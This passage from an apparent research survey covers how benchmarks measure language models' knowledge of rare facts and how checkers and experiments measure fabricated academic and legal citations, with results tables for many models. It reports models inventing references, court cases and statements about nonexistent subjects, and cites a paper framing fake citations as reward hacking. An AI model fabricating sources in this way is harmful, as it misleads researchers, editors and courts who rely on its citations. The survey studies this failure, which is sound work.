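The benchmark then ranks the entities from most to least popular and divides them into head, torso and tail where the running total of popularity reaches one-third and two-thirds. On IMDb, the head has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail over 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. The researchers used templates to write 18,171 questions, divided equally among the three groups.

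PopQA (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions by the popularity of the entity they ask about, as Pan and colleagues note. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) used frequency in a body of text instead. SimpleQA collects questions that models got wrong, so its questions are hard but not necessarily about rarely mentioned facts.

*Head-to-Tail* tested models from 2023, so its scores are out of date, but they show how differently two models can respond to questions they can't answer. The prompt told each model to answer "unsure" if it was not confident. The table gives the share of all questions in each group.

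| Group | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | LLaMA-33B right | LLaMA-33B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 29.4% | 17.2% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| Torso | 21.9% | 14.6% | 19.8% | 78.7% |
| Tail | 9.5% | 10.5% | 8.8% | 88.6% |

Both models answered far fewer tail questions than head questions correctly. LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, hardly ever abstained, so it gave more wrong answers on tail questions. ChatGPT gave fewer wrong answers on tail questions because it abstained more often, declining to answer about 80% of them, compared with 53% of head questions. Of the questions it did answer, it got 53% wrong in the tail and 37% wrong in the head.

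Accuracy depended on how popular the entity was, but not clearly on how common the type of fact was. When the researchers re-sorted the general-knowledge questions by how common the attribute was, ChatGPT scored 22.3% on rare attributes and 18.6% on more common ones. They suggest that databases tend to record unusual attributes only for famous entities, which appear often in models' training data. A question about a rare attribute is therefore not necessarily a long-tail question.

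### Separating rarity from difficulty

Questions about rare entities may also be harder in other ways, so a low score on them doesn't prove that rarity caused the errors. For example, a question about a famous actor might concern nationality, while one about an obscure actor might concern a minor credit. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to both *Head-to-Tail* and PopQA in *COMPARISONQA*. *Head-to-Tail* partly addresses the problem by using the same templates for all three groups, but it does not match individual questions.

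Each of the 283,455 questions in ComparisonQA applies to two entities of the same type, such as two universities, one with many recorded relationships in DBpedia and the other with few. The two versions of a question differ only in the entity's name, but they usually have different correct answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and their four answer options from descriptions of the entities. Three postgraduate students checked a sample of 200 pairs and judged 95.5% of them sound for both entities.

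All 16 models did worse on the rare entities. GPT-4o fell from 93.9% to 85.8% with no examples in the prompt. Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 75.6% to 61.0% with examples. Since the wording was the same, these drops are much better evidence that rarity itself causes errors.

In multiple-choice tests, an entity's name may give the answer away. For example, a model can guess which city the Sydney O-Class Tram ran in from the name alone. Zong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to avoid such questions but accepted that some would remain. They therefore ran a second round that also measured the tested model's uncertainty about the question and answer without the other options. When an answer had to pass both checks, the gap for Llama-3 8B widened from about 15 points to 21, apparently because guessing had inflated its scores on rare entities.

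Pairing doesn't make the answers equally easy to guess. The right answer for a famous university may be a large city that a model would guess anyway, while the answer for an obscure one may be a small town. A stricter design would also match the answers for popularity. The number of relationships in DBpedia is only a proxy for frequency in training text, so the size of the drop might change under another measure.

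Researchers can also adapt an existing test. According to *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), the CoLoTa dataset replaces the popular entities in two collections of commonsense questions with obscure ones. One of those collections asks whether Aristotle used a laptop. Answering the same question about a little-known philosopher requires the same reasoning but a rarer fact.

### Disputed facts in ElephantBench

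Pan and colleagues published ElephantBench in August 2026 to test whether models know more than one version of a fact. They began with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They used one language model to look for pairs of pages that disagreed about the same detail, and another to write questions about the disagreements. A web-searching program then looked for independent support for both versions, and human reviewers made the final check. Of 8,254 candidate questions, 1,094 were kept.

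The models had no web access. The prompt instructed them to give every value they could recall if sources disagreed, and to say so if they could recall none. The table shows results for six of the 32 models.

| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
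| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3's 52.4% differs from a usual accuracy score because a model that gave only one correct date would count as incomplete, although it had said nothing false. Some of the second accounts are also mistakes or early reports. For a question about how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, a full mark requires both 78 and 80, and none of the 32 models gave both. For Mother Teresa's birth date, the two accounts are 26 and 27 August 1910, and 18 models gave both, typically explaining that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th.

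The test by Pan and colleagues includes well-known people such as Mother Teresa, Marilyn Monroe and Frederick Douglass. The researchers chose facts from little-used pages, not facts about little-known people, and kept only those they could confirm elsewhere. The leading models failed outright on fewer than 3% of the questions, which suggests that most of these facts are not rare for them. In many cases, it is the second account of a fact that is rare.

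The researchers' document counts fit the idea that a model can learn a subject well and still miss a detail that few pages mention. For each question, they counted the pages in a public web collection that supported each account. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, models gave both accounts about 15 points more often. More support for the dominant account went with fewer outright failures but slightly fewer complete answers. These are correlations, and the public collection may differ from what any given model trained on.

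Kimi K3's two-point lead may be due to chance. The 1,094 questions cover only 402 underlying disagreements, and treating those 402 as the real sample gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and graded the answers, and it also took the test, scoring 45%. Human graders agreed with 90% to 93% of its grades on four leading models and ranked those models in the same order, so serious favouritism is unlikely.

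### Asking for everything a model knows

A fixed question can only test a fact that someone thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (*Beyond Questions*, 2026) instead asked models to list all the facts they could about a subject. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that a collection of Wikipedia and web pages supported, and recall, the share of facts from those pages that appeared in the model's list.

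A June 2026 comparison of results by popularity measured each subject's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. The comparison used 200 subjects from each of three popularity bands. The lowest band covers 62% of the subjects in the benchmark, and the highest covers 5%.

| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
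| Fewer than 20 | 34.0% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 34.0% | 64.2% | 36.8% | 42.8% |
| 50 or more | 47.2% | 62.2% | 47.2% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.4's recall rose with the subject's popularity, but its precision fell. This drop doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is less truthful about famous subjects, because a statement also lowers precision when the collected web pages neither support nor contradict it. In the study's main experiment, with 20 models, the pages contradicted only 7% of statements and left 44% undecided. The collection had up to 20 web documents per subject, which held on average 41% of the information found in 200. A model that knows a lot about a famous person may therefore have lower precision because it makes true statements that are missing from the collection.

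The prompt may also have contributed. It gave expected counts of 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which encourages a model to continue after it has given the facts it recalls most reliably. Neither explanation is complete, because DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose with the same prompt and collection. The two models seem to differ in how readily they make statements about obscure subjects. GPT-5.4 is more selective, and its higher precision at the bottom of the table comes with about the same recall.

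Giordano and Razniewski also asked the models about 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. The correct response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 abstained more reliably than the others but still made 213 statements about 22 of the subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 statements about 43, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91.

### What a long-tail subset of TruthfulQA would need

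Selecting a long-tail subset of TruthfulQA would require a measure of rarity, and the usual ones fit badly because many of its questions have no entity to look up. Page views for "mirror", for example, don't measure how often people write about the consequences of breaking one. A better method, borrowed from ElephantBench, would be to count the documents that repeat the myth and those that state the truth. The rarest questions would have few documents of either kind. Questions with many documents for the myth and few for the truth would be a different case, because the model could still copy a popular error.

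The subset would also need matched common questions, as in ComparisonQA. These are hard to write for TruthfulQA because changing the entity usually removes the myth. Lin and colleagues did this deliberately in their control questions when they replaced fortune cookies with chocolate chip cookies. Using an obscure regional biscuit instead would make the question test a rare fact rather than a misconception.

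To separate the effect of rarity from the effect of myths, a researcher would need four sets of questions: common subjects with and without a myth, and rare subjects with and without one. The rare myths could come from local legends and errors that circulate within a small profession. If models scored lower on the rare myths than on equally rare plain facts, that would suggest myths reduce accuracy beyond the effect of rarity. If the scores were the same, the failures would appear to come from a lack of knowledge.

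Most of those questions would have to be new, with new sources. Wikipedia supports many of TruthfulQA's existing answers but may have little on a local legend, and a single obscure web page is weak evidence for an answer key. ElephantBench's rule of finding independent support for each answer would help, but it would exclude the rarest facts, which may have only one source. Models also could not have memorised new questions from the public copies of TruthfulQA.

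The rarest tenth of the existing 817 questions is only about 82, which is too few. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is widest when p is 50%. With 82 questions, that widest margin is 10.8 points either way, so a sample of that size would be too small to reliably detect a drop like GPT-4o's 8 points on rare entities in ComparisonQA.

A margin of error of 3 points requires about 1,070 questions, more than TruthfulQA contains. The full TruthfulQA benchmark has a margin of 3.4 points at a score of 50%. Comparing questions about rare facts with questions about common ones requires even more, because with 1,070 separate questions in each group, the difference between the two scores would still have a margin of about 4.2 points. Reworded versions of the same questions can't substitute for new ones, because a model that lacks a fact will tend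 to miss every version. If candidate questions passed checking at the same rate as in ElephantBench, about 13%, a researcher would have to write about 8,100 to end up with 1,070.

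## How a reference is judged to be fabricated

A researcher can often tell whether a reference is real by searching for its title, but doing this by hand for hundreds of thousands of references is impractical, so large studies rely on automatic checkers. A checker can miss an invented reference or flag a real one, and either mistake changes the fabrication rate a study reports.

### From a reference to a verdict

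A 2021 conference paper cited Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" as part of the 2019 proceedings of IJCAI, an AI conference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran this reference through their checker, CiteVerifier, and describe the result in *GHOSTCITE*.

First, a program splits the reference into authors, title, venue and year. Reference styles vary widely, and text taken from a PDF often contains broken words, so even a correct title can be extracted with errors.

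The second step is to look up the reference. CiteVerifier searches its own earlier results, then DBLP (an index of computer science publications), then Google Scholar and finally the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model extracts the reference's details again in case the first attempt garbled them, and the search starts over. Other checkers query Crossref, where publishers register permanent identifiers called DOIs; OpenAlex, a broad open index of research; or PubMed, which covers medicine and biology.

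The third step is to compare the cited title with the closest title found. CiteVerifier counts the single-character insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other, then converts that count into a similarity between 0 and 1. It accepts anything above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. This is called fuzzy matching, and it allows for typing errors. Only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models.

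The Kenny and Keane reference failed the initial check. The real title begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning" and has a subtitle that makes it more than three times as long as the cited title. Manual searches of DBLP and Google Scholar for the cited title also found nothing. The reviewers eventually found the paper, which had the same authors and venue, and classed the reference as a metadata error.

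Two verdicts, real and fake, don't cover every case. A fuller scheme classes each reference as real, metadata error, fabricated or unverifiable. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises checkers that have no category for unresolved evidence, because an editor should correct a wrong year, reject an invented paper and keep looking when the evidence is unclear. It groups its own 12 codes under real, potential and hallucinated. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*, use valid, partially valid and hallucinated, with no separate label for unverifiable references.

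A search result doesn't prove that a work exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found one such record for a 2018 article on detecting malicious changes to computer chips. They could not find the article itself, and the record's volume and page numbers did not fit the journal. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) instruct the checker in *CiteAudit* to reject a reference if the only evidence for it is an unrelated paper's bibliography.

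### A real title with another work's authors

Suppose a model cites *TruthfulQA* but names Kalai and Nachum as its authors. The title is real, and both researchers have written papers on hallucination. A checker will detect the error only if it searches for a work with both that title and those authors and finds none.

CiteVerifier would mark this reference as valid because it compares only titles. Xu and colleagues ignored author errors at this stage because they were looking for works that nobody can trace. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, would call the reference fabricated because it combines a real title with a different work's authors, and so identifies a work that does not exist. Under the same rule, a reference to a real work with the wrong year or venue has a metadata error but still counts as real. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom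 References*, also count references with substantial mismatches in the author list, along with references to works that don't exist.

A reader who searches for the title will find the paper, so the reference is still partly useful, which is an argument for leniency. The arguments for strictness are that it credits the wrong people and that a model which joins one paper's title to another's authors has not reproduced any actual reference. Naboulsi concedes that this boundary is the part of the scheme most open to being called arbitrary.

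References that partly match a real paper are harder to judge. Shi and colleagues' checker accepts initials, missing accents and shortened author lists, but rejects a reference if different people have clearly replaced "a non-trivial subset" of the authors. Under that rule, a reference with one wrong name out of five could be accepted or rejected. If a study reports swapped authors separately, readers can apply their own rule.

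### Why an academic index cannot rule out a court decision

Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed record scholarly work and do not cover US court decisions, so searching them cannot distinguish a genuine ruling from an invented one. Naboulsi therefore checks legal citations against CourtListener instead of these indexes. CourtListener is a free archive of US court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project.

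CourtListener has gaps too, especially in unreported state decisions. If CourtListener has no match for a case, Naboulsi records the citation as unverifiable. Without that rule, the study would have counted obscure but real federal rulings as fabrications.

A record that contradicts a reference is better evidence of fabrication than a search that finds nothing. US case citations usually include a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example that pairs this number with the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Liu and colleagues count the citation as hallucinated because its name and number don't match, much like a real title listed with another work's authors.

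Statutes are easier to check than cases because a country's laws form a list that someone can, in principle, complete. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of models on Thai law, treats a citation as hallucinated if the law is not in its collection or has no section with that number. It excludes citations that can't be checked against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations or to repealed laws whose text is missing, so it never counts a real legal instrument as hallucinated just because the collection lacks it.

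How a study treats unverifiable citations can greatly change its result. Naboulsi's first lookup covered 40,840 citations and labelled 8,860 real, 17,504 fabricated and 14,476 unverifiable. The fabrication rate per reference is 43% if the unverifiable citations count as not fabricated, 66% if they are left out and 78% if they count as fabricated. These figures are from before Naboulsi corrected the lookup's many errors.

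### CiteAudit

Researchers test citation checkers on references they already know to be real or fake. CiteAudit has 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, divided into a generated set and a real-world set. Shi and colleagues built the generated set by collecting 3,586 real references and altering real ones to make 2,500 fakes: 1,000 with a wrong title, 1,000 with wrong authors, and 500 with a wrong venue, year or identifier. The real-world set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and public records. At least two of the researchers reviewed each citation, and they dropped any they could not agree on. Dropping these makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases.

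The table gives rates calculated from the published counts. GPTZero is a commercial detector, and the last row covers the checker that Shi and colleagues built.

| Checker | Generated: fakes caught | Generated: real flagged | Real-world: fakes caught | Real-world: real flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
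| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| CiteAudit's checker | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the generated set as fabricated, but nearly half of those in the real-world set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a smaller share of real references in the real-world set than in the generated set. A user who had seen only the results from the generated set would have badly misjudged both models.

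Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets. But GPTZero's false alarms on real references, which that comparison leaves out, rose from 17% to 47%. References in manuscripts are messier than database records, which may explain part of the rise. The researchers also found that commercial models did not reliably search when told to, and that users often couldn't see what evidence a verdict was based on.

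CiteAudit's checker did best overall on both sets, but the same team designed the checker and the benchmark. Their definition of a fake is broad enough to include real papers cited with the wrong venue, which would be metadata errors under a narrower definition. Some fakes are real references with an author removed, even though the checker's instructions allow shortened author lists.

### HALLMARK

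*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) classifies errors more finely, with 14 types across a set of 2,526 entries. The 1,036 valid entries are mostly papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the fakes by altering real entries or having language models invent plausible ones. They wrote others by hand to evade particular checks and took 108 from published papers.

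The next table covers the main development set of 1,119 entries. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of flags that would be right if 2% of references were fake, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Real flagged | Flags that are right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
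| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more fabricated references but did not reduce its false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check the rest.

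In the last row, a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, similarly settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat the program's score as an upper limit on how well the approach might work elsewhere.

Most models detected obvious fakes, such as references with placeholder author names. They did worst on swapped authors and on titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Many also tended to flag papers as fake if they were published after the model's training data ended. On a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of the real ones as fake.

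The scores also depend on the prompt and the date of the test. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 points but barely changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. An audit of the benchmark also reclassified 27 papers in the development set as real.

Four of the 14 error types involve real works cited with wrong details. If flagging these counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage system. A conference would therefore have to decide which errors it wants to catch before choosing a checker.

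Xu and colleagues report much worse results for language models as judges. They asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025, with online search enabled, to judge a hundred references, half of them valid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by labeling nearly every reference invalid. The newer models tested in HALLMARK may be better judges, but they may also have memorized the benchmark's real entries, which come from prominent conferences.

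### LePhantomCite

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test checkers on US legal citations. It contains 1,300 passages with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have errors. A thousand passages come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a court decided. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 by hand and found only 42 correct.

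The benchmark covers five errors: a case that does not exist, a name that doesn't match the case number, a wrong page, an altered quotation and a misdescribed ruling. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a database lookup can identify the first two, but a checker needs the text of the opinion to identify the others. A citation to a real case that does not support the lawyer's claim is called misgrounded.

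GPT-5, using search tools and an average of 15.3 steps per passage, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its flags were right. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, because the benchmark treats citations that the researchers did not alter as correct. In other briefs written before chatbots, the same system found several errors that lawyers had made.

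Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, with 52.8% detected, compared with 83.2% of misdescribed rulings and 95.2% of altered quotations. This was partly because free sources often lack page numbers, and the commercial databases that have them require a subscription. A litigant without a lawyer may therefore be unable to check a citation that the opposing side can check in minutes.

### A checker tested against human labels

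In Naboulsi's study, database lookup alone agreed with blind human labels on 46% of 50 hand-checked citations. The lookup could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one its sources didn't cover. Naboulsi therefore had a language model with web search re-judge all 31,980 citations that the lookup had classified as fabricated or unverifiable.

With this second stage, agreement on the 50 citations rose to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi then ran a harder test on 150 citations with a larger share of fabrications. When the results were weighted to match the full collection, the two-stage checker was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for calling everything real. It caught 78.1% of the fabricated citations, and 78.1% of its "fabricated" verdicts were right.

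The harder test also exposed a design mistake. The second stage had skipped every citation that the lookup marked as real, because those verdicts were assumed to be reliable. Naboulsi checked 20 of the verdicts and found only 12 correct. Re-judging 6,852 of the skipped citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers that contained a fabricated citation when the prompt asked for sources from 57% to 74%.

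The language model's verdicts also shifted during the run. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations hardly changed. Over the same period, the share of verdicts reached with no recorded search rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. Searching later recovered, but the share labeled fabricated stayed near 50%, and Naboulsi could not establish why. When the model judged 500 of the citations again, about one in six verdicts changed.

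The model judged some references unverifiable because it couldn't access a page, rather than because it doubted the work. In the group of 6,852, its explanations mentioned a blocked page for about a quarter of the unverifiable verdicts. The human labels also have a weakness, because Naboulsi assigned all of them and nobody measured how often a second person would have disagreed.

### How checker error distorts a rate

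Sensitivity is the share of fabricated references that a checker flags. Specificity is the share of real references that it does not flag, so the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

Xu and colleagues estimated their checker's accuracy on references that language models had written. In random samples of 400 "valid" and 400 "invalid" verdicts, all of the "valid" verdicts and 392 of the "invalid" ones were correct. The eight references wrongly flagged as invalid were four sources that weren't papers, one work from outside the field and three works that the indexes covered poorly.

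These figures describe verdicts, but we can use them to estimate a false-positive rate. CiteVerifier called 166,876 references invalid and 164,933 valid. If 2% of the "invalid" verdicts were wrong, it flagged about 3,300 of roughly 168,300 real references, which is also about 2%.

A 2% false-positive rate matters much more when few references are fabricated than when half are. Suppose a collection has 100,000 references and 0.3% are fabricated. A checker that catches all 300 fabricated references will also flag 1,994 of the 99,700 real ones. Only 13% of its flags are right, and it flags 2.3% of the collection, nearly eight times the true fabrication rate.

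If sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can work back to the true rate. The flagged rate is the true rate times sensitivity, plus the share of real references times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.02294 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.98 − 1), which recovers the 0.3%. For the references written by language models, the correction lowers the rate only from 50.3% to 49.3%.

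The formula is unreliable when fabrication is rare. Eight errors in 400 are consistent with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 4%. In the example, a rate of 1% would give a corrected fabrication rate of 1.3%, and a rate of 4% would give a negative number. With so few fabrications, a person has to check each flagged reference.

Specificity also varies between collections. Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references from published papers. A 2% false-positive rate would have produced about 44,000 false alarms, but only 2,530 flags remained after they removed extraction errors, so the 13% in the example does not describe the checker's performance on those papers. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing the flags and confirmed 739 (29%) as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had metadata errors. Another 1,301 were real works, and 490 were sources such as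 websites.

Reviewing flagged references removes false alarms but can't find fabrications that the checker missed. Xu and colleagues also examined 400 unflagged references and found none invalid. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.75% of the unflagged references could still be invalid, or about 16,000 in a collection of this size. To show that the checker had missed no more than the 739 it caught, they would have needed to examine about 9,000 unflagged references and find none invalid.

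## Experiments that ask models for references

Researchers usually measure how often models invent references by asking for references on a set of topics. They send every model the same request, extract the references from the replies and look each one up with a checker of the kind described above. The fabrication rate they find depends on what they count, how they word the request and whether the model can search. A few experiments put citations into the prompt instead of asking for them. For instance, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests whether citations in the prompt mislead the model.

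### Rates per reference and per response

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Two of its responses contain no references, and the other eight contain four each. Five of those eight include exactly one fabricated reference. The fabrication rate is 15.6% per reference (5 of 32) but 50% per response (5 of 10). Excluding the two responses without references raises the per-response rate to 62.5% (5 of 8).

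As a response lists more references, its chance of containing at least one fabrication rises further above the fabrication rate per reference. If each reference independently has the same probability p of being fabricated, the chance of at least one fabrication among k references is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, this is 19% for two references and 65% for ten.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of models. A model that gives two references per response and invents 20% of them will have at least one fabrication in 36% of its responses. It looks worse per reference than a model that gives ten and invents 10%, but better per response. The rate per reference is more useful for checking a bibliography entry by entry, and the rate per response for deciding whether to trust a whole answer.

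### Closed-book rates

The best-known early figures come from an experiment by Walters and Wilder (2023), which *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* summarises. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, though both models are long out of date.

In a much larger test, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. They switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning for half of the requests. Their checker, CiteVerifier, classified 50.29% of the 331,809 references they could extract as invalid. The table gives the share of invalid references for each model.

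| Model | Without search | With search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |
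| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The overall invalid-reference rate of 50.29% depends on this particular mix of models and is a poor guide to any one of them. It gives less weight to models that often failed to produce the required format, because Xu and colleagues could not extract references from those replies. UI-TARS and Hunyuan failed most often and also had high rates of invalid references. Weighting each model equally raises the average to 53.2%.

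In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M.Z. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. All ten could answer without retrieval, and the test appears to have been closed-book. The models produced 69,557 references. A program compared each one with records in three databases and scored it out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title, 20% on the authors and 20% on the year. The table shows the share of references that scored below 80, which is the rate Naser reports, and the share that scored below 65.

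| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The second column is probably closer to the true fabrication rate. Of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, a model with web search classified 71 as real. Counting such references as real lowers the rate for the whole audit from 41.7% to 17.4%.

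Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing them, since only 6% of the references that scored below 80 bore no detectable resemblance to an indexed work. But resemblance is weak evidence that a model started from a real reference, because an invented title on a narrow subject will share many words with real ones.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini had a much lower rate than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than Haiku 3.5. The larger model did better in both pairs that Naser compared by size (GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, and Llama 4 Maverick with Llama 4 Scout). All of these differences have the same direction under the looser threshold.

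Fabrication rates from different experiments are hard to compare, even for the same model. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was about 14% both in Xu and colleagues' test and in Naser's audit with the looser threshold. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 44% without search in Xu and colleagues' test but 12% in Naser's audit. The topics, prompts and checkers all differed, so any of them could explain the gap.

### How the topic and wording change the rate

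Models invent fewer references in fields that people write about a lot online. In Naser's audit, the rate was 26.6% for AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose papers appear mainly in subscription journals. Across Xu and colleagues' 13 models, the rate ranged from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. Even DeepSeek V3.1, the best of them, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in its worst field. In a test by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser cites, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

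The real works that models name tend to be famous. In Naser's audit, the real references had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the four fields. Xu and colleagues tested whether models therefore run out of real works when asked for a long list, and found no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30.

Models are especially likely to give invalid references when asked for recent work. In Xu and colleagues' test, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. A model can't have learned about papers published after its training data ended, and papers from shortly before then have had little time to attract discussion. Naser found that all ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational"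 ones. The published averages for the two requests, 74.1% and 55.0%, are both higher than the 41.7% for the whole audit, so the direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Naser also put the same topics to the models without asking for references. None of the 3,030 replies contained a citation that the program could recognise, and Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. In this condition, the program deliberately required at least two signs of a formal reference, such as an author and year together with a journal name, so it would have missed a passing mention of an invented study. The result therefore shows only that these models seldom write bibliographies unasked.

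*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents generated with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. The abstract gives no rates and doesn't mention whether the systems could search. The finding needs a larger test because the 36 documents were spread over four systems and several kinds of prompt.

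### Requests for court cases

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on US case law without search. Its 23,646 items were built from 1,000 court opinions and cover five tasks. In one task, the model reads a description of a legal problem taken from an opinion and must list the cases the court cited. In another, it gets some of those cases and must supply the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both tasks, with F1 scores of 6.8 and 6.4 out of 100. Size and specialist training made little difference. On the first task, Llama 3.1 scored 3.8 with 70 billion parameters and 1.5 with 8 billion, and SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, also scored 3.8.

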